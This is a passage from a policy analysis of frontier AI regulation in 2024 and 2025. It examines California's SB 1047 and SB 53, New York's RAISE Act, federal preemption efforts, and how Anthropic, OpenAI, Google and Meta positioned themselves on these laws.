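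The best comparison for Britain is the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*. One edition came out just before the renaming and another a year later. The later edition's assessment was no more reassuring, and it was more worrying on biological misuse.

A new remit can still affect what the public learns about AI's dangers, because institutes report on what they test. The British institute could publish less about bias without models having become less biased. If CAISI tests only for "demonstrable" risks, it may find little evidence about loss of control because few of its staff are looking for it.

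### Elections, China, Washington and growth

Elections explain the American change but make the British one harder to understand. British voters chose the party that had promised more regulation, but in office it followed roughly the policy that the losing party had offered.

Another popular explanation is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 seemed to rival leading American systems at much lower cost. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, suffered record stock-market losses. Kraus quotes an influential Trump donor who called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

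R1 came too late to have started either government's change. Trump had promised thirteen months before its release to repeal Biden's order, and he revoked the order the day R1 came out. Britain had published its Opportunities Action Plan a week before. But R1 may have hardened their positions afterwards. CAISI's instructions to assess "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition are consistent with that.

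In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that competition with China does not justify weaker rules, because leads in AI don't last long enough to be worth the sacrifice. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. An advocate of deregulation could answer that every delay matters more when the lead is so small, but this assumes the rules cause serious delay, and Biden's reporting duty probably caused little.

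Pressure from Washington better explains Britain's behaviour after January 2025. Most of the "handful of companies" that Labour meant to regulate were American. In February, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital measures he thought discriminated against American firms. Biden had imposed reporting duties of his own, so a British bill would have caused little trouble with him, but it could now provoke a trade dispute. Kyle had also lost part of his argument for a law, since the United States was no longer "moving ahead" of Britain on safeguards.

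This explanation doesn't cover the whole delay, because Labour had been in office for six months before Trump's inauguration, and the Opportunities plan was already finished by then. Britain's economy had grown slowly for more than a decade, and Labour had made growth its main goal. That was already true when the party wrote its manifesto, so slow growth alone cannot explain why it changed course. An opposition party can promise growth and regulation without choosing between them, but once Labour was in government, it needed investment from some of the companies it had promised to regulate.

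The companies also had an obvious interest in delay. Kraus thinks industry lobbying has probably helped to turn governments away from discussing risk, but his most detailed example is Mistral in France. The evidence that lobbying stopped the British bill is mostly circumstantial. It would take records of what the companies told ministers to show whether they asked for the delay or ministers decided on it themselves.

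Labour's delay looks more like strategic repositioning than a change of belief about the danger. Its promise carried little political risk in opposition, but in office the government wanted investment, and later it also faced possible retaliation from Trump. It continued to fund an institute to test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought those dangers had passed. Ministers may also have come to believe that a national law would work badly without American support. That change of belief about the law, rather than the danger, would have led to the same delay.

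## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In 2024 California came closer to a binding law on catastrophic AI risk than Britain or the US Congress. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, SB 1047. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version by 49 to 15 on 28 August, the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom then had a month to sign or veto it. A company that wrote to Sacramento that August had reason to think its letter might determine whether it faced a new law, a risk Altman did not face to a comparable degree when he asked Congress for licences in 2023.

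### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, the same number of operations as in Biden's executive order. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

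The bill targeted "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. Harm caused by information from a model did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information elsewhere.

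Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a copy of the protocol, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. The shutdown duty applied only to training and to copies of the model the developer controlled, not to copies other people had downloaded.

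Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it made that judgement itself and did not need anyone's permission to release the model. It had to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after release, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

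The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or ask a court to stop a violation.

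The bill would have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the state, even if their employer had broken no law. Existing law mainly protected people who reported violations, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Legislators strengthened this part of the bill in June, soon after workers at OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for more freedom to warn the public.

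### The bill and the promises of 2023

SB 1047 required much of what AI companies had proposed or promised a year earlier, and in some respects less.

| Subject | Companies' proposals and promises in 2023 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Altman and Microsoft propose licences | No licence; a statement to the attorney general after release |
| Standards | Altman proposes tests that a model must pass before release, under government standards | The developer writes its own protocol and judges its own results, with a duty of reasonable care |
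| Testing | Seven companies promise the White House to test models before release | A legal duty, with records |
| Theft of models | The same companies promise to protect model weights | A legal duty from before training starts |
| Audits | Altman proposes compulsory independent audits | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
| Data centres | Microsoft proposes licences for them | Operators must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model |
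| Liability, incident reports, whistleblowers | Not among Altman's three proposals to the Senate | All included |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime" and broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". It also described the models the bill covered as "not yet known to exist". Altman had also wanted to exempt models that existed in 2023.

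Wiener was right that SB 1047 mostly required large developers to do what they had already said they would do. The important difference was that they could be taken to court under the bill if they failed to do it, whereas breaking their promises to the White House would bring them bad publicity.

### How Anthropic changed the bill

The bill had been stricter in the spring. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. If it could not, it had to add safeguards before training. The June version would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. This was close to pre-release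 approval, but by a private auditor rather than the government. The final bill kept the audits but dropped the certificate.

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state was likely to choose badly. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety protocol but thought the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, a developer would be liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

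Wiener announced a long list of amendments on 15 August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty of reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. They also removed the penalty of perjury and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Many of the changes followed Anthropic's requests, but the amendments left out several others.

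| Anthropic's request in July | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against dishonesty, a missing or ignored protocol, or imminent catastrophe | Mostly granted, but a court could still stop other violations early |
| Let courts consider the quality of a protocol when they judge reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though an existing agency took over some of its work |
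| Drop the customer checks by data centres | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused, apart from lighter duties for contractors |

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It especially liked the requirement that companies tell the truth about their safety protocols, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public. It still worried about vague audit rules and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

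Amodei did not formally endorse the bill, and Anthropic's position became more favourable only after the bill became easier to comply with. But Anthropic described the danger in much the same way in both letters, and in August it predicted that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". It had also told legislators in advance which changes would win its support. If it had only wanted to stop the bill, it would have had little reason to write Newsom a favourable letter after winning half of those changes.

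Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 in 2025 than it had been in August 2024, when it told Newsom that the bill let each company decide the details of its own safety protocol. In endorsing SB 53, Wiener's 2025 transparency bill, Anthropic contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That criticism fits the bill Wiener introduced better than the amended version Newsom received.

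### OpenAI's letter

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company supported the goal of making sure that developers built and released frontier models safely, and it did not dispute that AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it argued that federal agencies with the right expertise should handle these risks as matters of national security, and that states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the few specialists available. OpenAI also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

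In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true. OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to a new state board, but not to the tests, the audits or the shutdown duty. Wiener also pointed out that a company could not escape the law by leaving the state, since the bill covered any developer doing business in California.

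Some former OpenAI employees publicly disagreed with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left earlier that year, supported stronger rules before OpenAI sent its letter. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," he said in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to raise concerns. After the letter, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed.

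Current employees spoke up too. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reported that staff at the three companies had signed a letter backing the bill. All three companies had objected to it, so the signatories risked displeasing their employers. They may not have been typical of their colleagues, but they had seen more of the companies' safety work than most outsiders, and they did not think it made a law unnecessary.

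### Google, Meta, Musk and the trade associations

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Meta's letter, from its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, was the company's first comment on state-level AI regulation, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Sherman argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly by making them liable for events they could not prevent. He shared the aim of safe development but objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

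Elon Musk endorsed the bill in late August, even though it could have cost him money: his company xAI was training frontier models and would have had to comply. He had also warned about the dangers of AI for about ten years. But he was suing OpenAI, which the bill would have burdened too.

Trade associations opposed the bill throughout. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber, 2024). After the August amendments, the coalition still complained of "untenable liability risks" in a letter posted by CCIA (2024), a technology trade group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature.

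NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent by a coalition, went further than OpenAI or Meta and disputed the danger itself. It called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Google and Meta are members of NetChoice. A company can keep its own warnings on record while its trade association tells a governor that the harms are theoretical, though members do not necessarily agree with every letter.

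### Would Congress have acted?

OpenAI's main argument depended on Congress acting, but in August 2024 Congress was not close to passing a law on frontier models. The licensing framework of 2023 had not advanced, and a presidential election was less than three months away. OpenAI cited Biden's executive order as a sign of federal progress, but Republicans had already promised to repeal it.

Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be "best handled at the federal level", but it supported state action because it feared that Congress would not act in time. Wiener made the same argument, citing data privacy, where California had passed its own law while Congress failed to pass one.

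OpenAI did put some effort into federal legislation. It told Wiener that it had endorsed three bills in Congress:

- the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress
- the CREATE AI Act, which would widen access to resources for AI research
- the NSF AI Education Act, which would train more people to work with AI

OpenAI introduced these as examples of bills "to regulate frontier AI models", but by OpenAI's own descriptions, none would have required a developer to test a model, submit to an audit or pay for a catastrophe. Backing the institute was useful because it would have helped the government learn about the risks, but it was not a federal substitute for SB 1047.

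SB 1047 would not have applied wherever federal law preempted it, so California could pass it and Congress could still replace it later. The bill also required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which partly addressed OpenAI's point about expertise. OpenAI's best objection was that a state prosecutor would still have had to decide when a biological risk was unreasonable, probably without access to classified information. This objection applied more to enforcement than to testing or disclosure.

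### The opponents' best case

In August 2024, conflict between state AI laws was a worry about the future. Senator Scott Wiener's office called SB 1047's safeguards "first-in-the-nation" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, so no similar law yet existed elsewhere for the bill to contradict. Conflicting laws can be a real burden, because each state could define a frontier model or reasonable care differently, and a developer can't easily release a different model in each.

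The objection from open-source developers was stronger. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. Nor can the company watch for misuse and block it, as it could if it sold access through its own servers. SB 1047 would still have required the original developer to take reasonable care over most altered copies as well as its own, so the cautious response would have been to stop publishing weights. Small firms and universities depend on published models that they could never afford to train. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would harm open-source development and leave AI even more concentrated "in the hands of a few large, tech companies".

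Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised the same problem in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a July federal report that recommended monitoring open models but not yet restricting them. She also warned that developers would have to build "kill switches" into software that other businesses relied on. She was at least partly mistaken about this, because the Assembly committee had explained in June that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control.

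The bill's supporters replied, in the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still publish a model if it tested the model first and reasonably judged it safe. The August amendments also made clear that a developer was responsible only if its model had materially helped to cause the harm. These provisions would have been enough to let developers publish most open models. But the bill would have discouraged them from publishing a model that could help someone build a weapon, as it was intended to.

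Opponents also argued that California should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models. NetChoice wanted laws that held "bad actors directly responsible". This works for fraud and deepfakes, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim, but it works badly for a biological attack, because the attacker may be dead or beyond reach and nobody could compensate the victims. In its July letter, Anthropic added that courts rightly would not blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its machine to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

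Lofgren's most serious objection was that the science was not ready. Researchers had not yet agreed on tests that could show whether a model might cause critical harm, so she thought legislators were basing liability on guidance that did not exist. Anthropic accepted that the science was immature but wanted flexible rules, while Lofgren wanted to set the bill aside for further study. Her argument would have applied equally to a federal law. OpenAI quoted her on the threat to California's economy but left out her objection about the science.

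These opponents cannot all have been protecting a frontier company. Mozilla makes a web browser and has spent much of its history competing with large technology firms. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, joined its letter asking for responsibility to be "tailored and proportionate" (Mozilla, 2024). Lofgren had an interest in the Bay Area's prosperity, but she had never asked for licences, so her opposition was not a reversal. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, among others, so its warning about lost investment was less impartial.

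Eight members of Congress, including Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill (Fortune, 2024), and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a second letter that welcomed the changes but still cited "substantial problems".

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

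Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size. He said a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Newsom's point about small models was reasonable, since cost and computing power are rough guides to danger and developers keep finding ways to do more with less. But it supports adding dangerous small models to the bill, not leaving the largest ones out. His point about high-risk settings applies to AI systems that screen job applicants or diagnose patients, but not to the dangers that SB 1047 addressed, because a would-be terrorist could get help from an ordinary chatbot.

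Newsom also had economic and political reasons to be careful. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had heard objections from Nancy Pelosi as well as from industry. He was not against regulating AI in general, since he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month before the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which required frontier developers to disclose their safety practices but dropped SB 1047's liability rules. That makes it more plausible that he objected to SB 1047 in particular, although SB 53 was also much easier for the companies to accept.

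### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

In 2023 Altman had asked for a federal agency, not state laws, so OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 without literally contradicting him. OpenAI still acknowledged the danger, which rules out the simplest explanation for its opposition, that it had stopped believing AI was dangerous. It also did not claim to have learned that testing or audits worked badly.

If OpenAI still wanted those rules and objected only to a state imposing them, it could have supported SB 1047 until Congress replaced it with a federal law, or listed the changes it needed, as Anthropic did. OpenAI's letter proposed no changes, though the company mentioned several months of contact with Wiener's staff and may have asked for some privately. Strategic repositioning explains OpenAI's response better than a preference for federal law does.

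However, companies with similarly high stakes took different positions on the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained very large models, already had safety frameworks, and would have faced the same penalties. Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, while OpenAI asked for federal rules instead. Anthropic may have been more worried about catastrophe. It had also built its reputation on safety, so a law that made competitors match its precautions would have been less of a burden to it than to them.

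OpenAI had said it preferred federal rules, but when Altman testified to the US Senate nine months after the letter, he did not ask for compulsory tests or audits.

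## State laws and federal preemption in 2025

OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that frontier AI is a federal matter. In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress were considering preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. This gave the companies several chances to say what they wanted the federal government to do instead. Preemption can replace state rules with a federal one or simply remove them. A company that complains about fifty sets of rules might want either, so what it proposed as a replacement matters more than the complaint.

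### What the companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the leading companies replied in March. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" to keep it informed about AI's risks and capabilities. In return, participating companies would get protection from state rules on "frontier model security", such as SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that such laws benefited China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

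The federal office in Lehane's plan would coordinate technical standards, share classified intelligence about threats and check foreign models for backdoors. He suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute for the purpose. In June the Commerce Department gave the renamed institute, CAISI, much the same work, though that doesn't prove officials took the idea from OpenAI. One of Lehane's general principles was that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable if they did not, but his detailed plan did not require them to follow such standards. Companies could also decline to deal with the office, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted a federal agency that could take away a company's licence.

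Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, which Google called "properly a federal prerogative". Google complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and too little to the harm bad regulation can do, but it did not say the risks had shrunk. It still wanted industry and allied governments to write standards for the national security risks of frontier systems. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Google also did not want developers to "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". That position rules out the sort of liability that SB 1047 would have created.

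Meta spent most of its submission defending open models. It warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, Meta also complained that differing state rules would raise its costs and stifle innovation.

Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks, and asked it to preserve the AI Safety Institute. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that if evidence showed that AI posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. This conditional request was much weaker than a licensing requirement, but it went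 beyond the voluntary scheme that OpenAI proposed. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would slow its Chinese competitors as well as any Chinese weapons programme.

Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft mentioned preemption, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* in Obsolete. Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" of rules but did not explicitly ask the federal government to override them.

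All these companies were writing to an administration whose vice president had just mocked "hand-wringing about safety", so their tone is poor evidence of what they believed, and their requests are better evidence. Anthropic was writing to the same administration as OpenAI and Google, but it still raised the possibility of compulsory tests, using the language of national security, which the administration liked.

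### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have gone further than OpenAI's proposal. Hung (2026) quotes the original text, which barred states from acting to "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. There were narrow exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws. The ban would have covered rules on hiring software and deepfakes as well as laws on catastrophic risk, and the House proposed no federal rules to replace them. According to Time's *Senators reject 10-year ban on state-level AI regulation*, critics argued that Congress had passed no significant technology rules in decades, so a ban on state laws might in effect mean no AI regulation at all.

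The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, changed how the bill would limit state AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explains that the House version would have banned state enforcement directly, while the committee's text of 5 June would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI. The committee probably made the change because provisions in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, have to concern spending or revenue.

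Cruz then tried to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where the music industry wanted protection from AI imitations of singers' voices. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and spared laws protecting children and performers. Critics noticed that states still could not have enforced those laws if the laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

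Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete it once he had lost, and until hours before the vote, one campaigner against it thought it might survive. Opponents talked less about catastrophe than about other issues. Most Republican governors signed a letter defending the states' right to regulate, and bereaved parents wrote about chatbots and suicide.

Companies largely left the lobbying to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* reported that the head of INCOMPAS, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, pressed the Senate to keep the moratorium. American Edge, which had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told a news outlet that it was spending seven figures on advertisements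 supporting the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the "top priority" for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

Microsoft had not asked for preemption in its March submission. The House had not yet proposed the moratorium, so Microsoft didn't contradict itself. But anyone relying on its signed statements would have missed what was apparently its main aim in Congress three months later.

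According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the federal effort to preempt state laws and argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards.

A company that wants federal safety rules has a reason to be wary of a moratorium on state laws, because those laws put pressure on Congress to write a national one. Without that pressure, Congress would have less reason to act. Supporters of a moratorium could reply that companies already had to comply with different laws in different states and could not wait for Congress. That is a fair reply for laws on hiring or privacy, which several states had passed, but no state yet had a frontier safety law in force.

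### SB 53, California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. In their June 2025 report, quoted in a California State Senate press release, the experts wrote that evidence of weapons risks and "loss of control concerns" had grown since their March draft. Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, reflected their findings, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

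SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. MultiState (2025) reports that developers with revenue of at least $500 million must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) adds that developers must publicly disclose their safety standards and that whistleblowers who raise concerns about critical risks are protected. The law also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster and requires officials to recommend updates every year.

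| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers write, publish and follow one | Large developers write and publish one |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
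| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Liability for a catastrophe | The attorney general can seek damages | Left to existing law |

SB 53 came close to what Anthropic had asked California for in July 2024, but it left out Anthropic's proposed liability for poor safety protocols.

Anthropic endorsed the bill, while saying it would prefer a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had already said much the same about SB 1047, though the Future of Life Institute treats the preference as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action.

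Other companies were less hostile than they had been a year earlier. Wiener asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views in a July letter, and most industry executives stayed neutral, according to a newsletter from Project Liberty. A Meta spokesman said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and called SB 53 "a step in that direction" (TechCrunch, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*). Wiener had removed most of what Meta complained about in 2024, so its softer position is what one would expect if it had objected to the design of the earlier bill.

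Google took no prominent position of its own on SB 53, but TechNet, a trade association that represents it, opposed the bill. TechNet argued that the bill was too broad and that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. The security concern has some merit, since a detailed account of a company's safeguards might help someone get around them. However, the leading companies, including Google, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and most had already done so.

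### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

Some observers count OpenAI among the opponents of SB 53, while the Future of Life Institute lists it as having "no public stance". The main evidence is a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before he signed the bill. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name SB 53, ask for a veto or criticise any of the bill's provisions.

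Lehane asked for a safe harbour. He wanted California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. By his account, OpenAI already met both conditions, because it had announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with CAISI. If Newsom had agreed, OpenAI would not have had to do anything more to comply with California's law.

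The request was reasonable for the EU code. The code's safety chapter is demanding, and a company that follows it has already done much of the work that SB 53 requires, so Lehane could fairly say that repeating the paperwork would not improve safety. He also argued that federal testers had access to sensitive information and security expertise that a state lacked, which was one of OpenAI's better arguments against SB 1047.

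But Lehane asked for either condition to be enough. Agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and he did not specify what one would have to contain. Under his proposal, a company could have satisfied California by negotiating an agreement with federal officials, without publishing a safety framework. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical blog post on nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal an attack on the "core mechanisms" of bills such as SB 53. That fairly describes what the safe harbour would have done, whatever Lehane intended.

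OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53, but it tried to exempt itself from laws of that kind, so saying it had "no public stance" understates what it did.

The letter also fits badly with Lehane's complaint to the White House in March that some state laws were modelled on the EU's and could be burdensome. Five months later he offered the EU's code as a substitute for California's rules. In both documents he wanted to keep OpenAI free of additional duties under state law. OpenAI (2025) warned in its public summary of the letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety", and said that it had consistently argued for federal guidelines. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so OpenAI had been consistent in wanting the federal government to act, but it had changed its position on what that government should require.

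OpenAI's response to SB 53 is therefore limited evidence about the company's position. A lighter bill can resolve complaints about audits and liability, but OpenAI's main complaint was that a state was making the rules. On that point alone, its coolness towards SB 53 is consistent with its 2024 letter. The complaint is less convincing, however, because OpenAI also wanted participation to be voluntary in the federal scheme it proposed in March.

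### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. MultiState described the act as similar to SB 53 and thought that matching laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register with the state from November 2026. Registration was the less strict of the two options in Altman's 2023 written testimony.

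The companies again mostly left the opposition to others. Meta opposed the act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to the Future of Life Institute. An industry group with ties to Google argued that the act was too broad and might conflict with federal policy. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also criticised the bill before it became law. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when Hochul signed it, while also calling for federal legislation, according to the New York Times and TechCrunch, though by then neither company could gain much by opposing it.

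| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it | Its policy head criticised the bill; the company expressed support at the signing | Opposed it in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No formal position; asked for a safe harbour | Expressed support at the signing | Asked for it |
| Google | Sent a letter of concern | Its trade association opposed it | A linked group opposed it | Asked for it |
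| Meta | Sent a letter of concern | Called it a step in the right direction | Affiliated groups opposed it | Supported it |

Elon Musk had endorsed SB 1047, but the Future of Life Institute found no public position from his company xAI on either of the lighter laws.

The similarity of the two laws weakens the argument that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier safety. A developer that has written a framework to comply with California's law has done much of the work needed to comply with New York's. The argument would become stronger if later states copied neither law, or if amendments made these two less similar.

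### The executive order of December 2025

The push for preemption continued after the Senate's vote in July. By late August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The New Republic reported that Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed again. Wiener compared the idea to *Night of the Living Dead* because "it keeps coming back".

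In December Trump signed an executive order intended to prevent states from enacting their own AI laws, in favour of a single national policy. The administration had not yet established that policy two months later, when Gold described the order in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. He can tell federal lawyers to challenge it in court or try to attach conditions to federal money, but full preemption has to come from Congress. OpenAI's Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote in March that it would "require an act of Congress". Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and SB 53 remained law. The order therefore made state laws riskier to pass and less certain to last, but it did not give the companies the uniform rule they said they wanted.

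### Money

Some of the people and companies in this dispute also spent heavily on elections. Three super PACs that favour light regulation of AI appeared in August and September 2025: Leading the Future and two that Meta funded. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates.

| Recipient | Aim | Who paid | Amount |
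|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A national framework instead of state AI laws | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and several of its top investors | More than $100 million together |
| Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project | Light regulation of AI | Meta | Reportedly tens of millions of dollars each |
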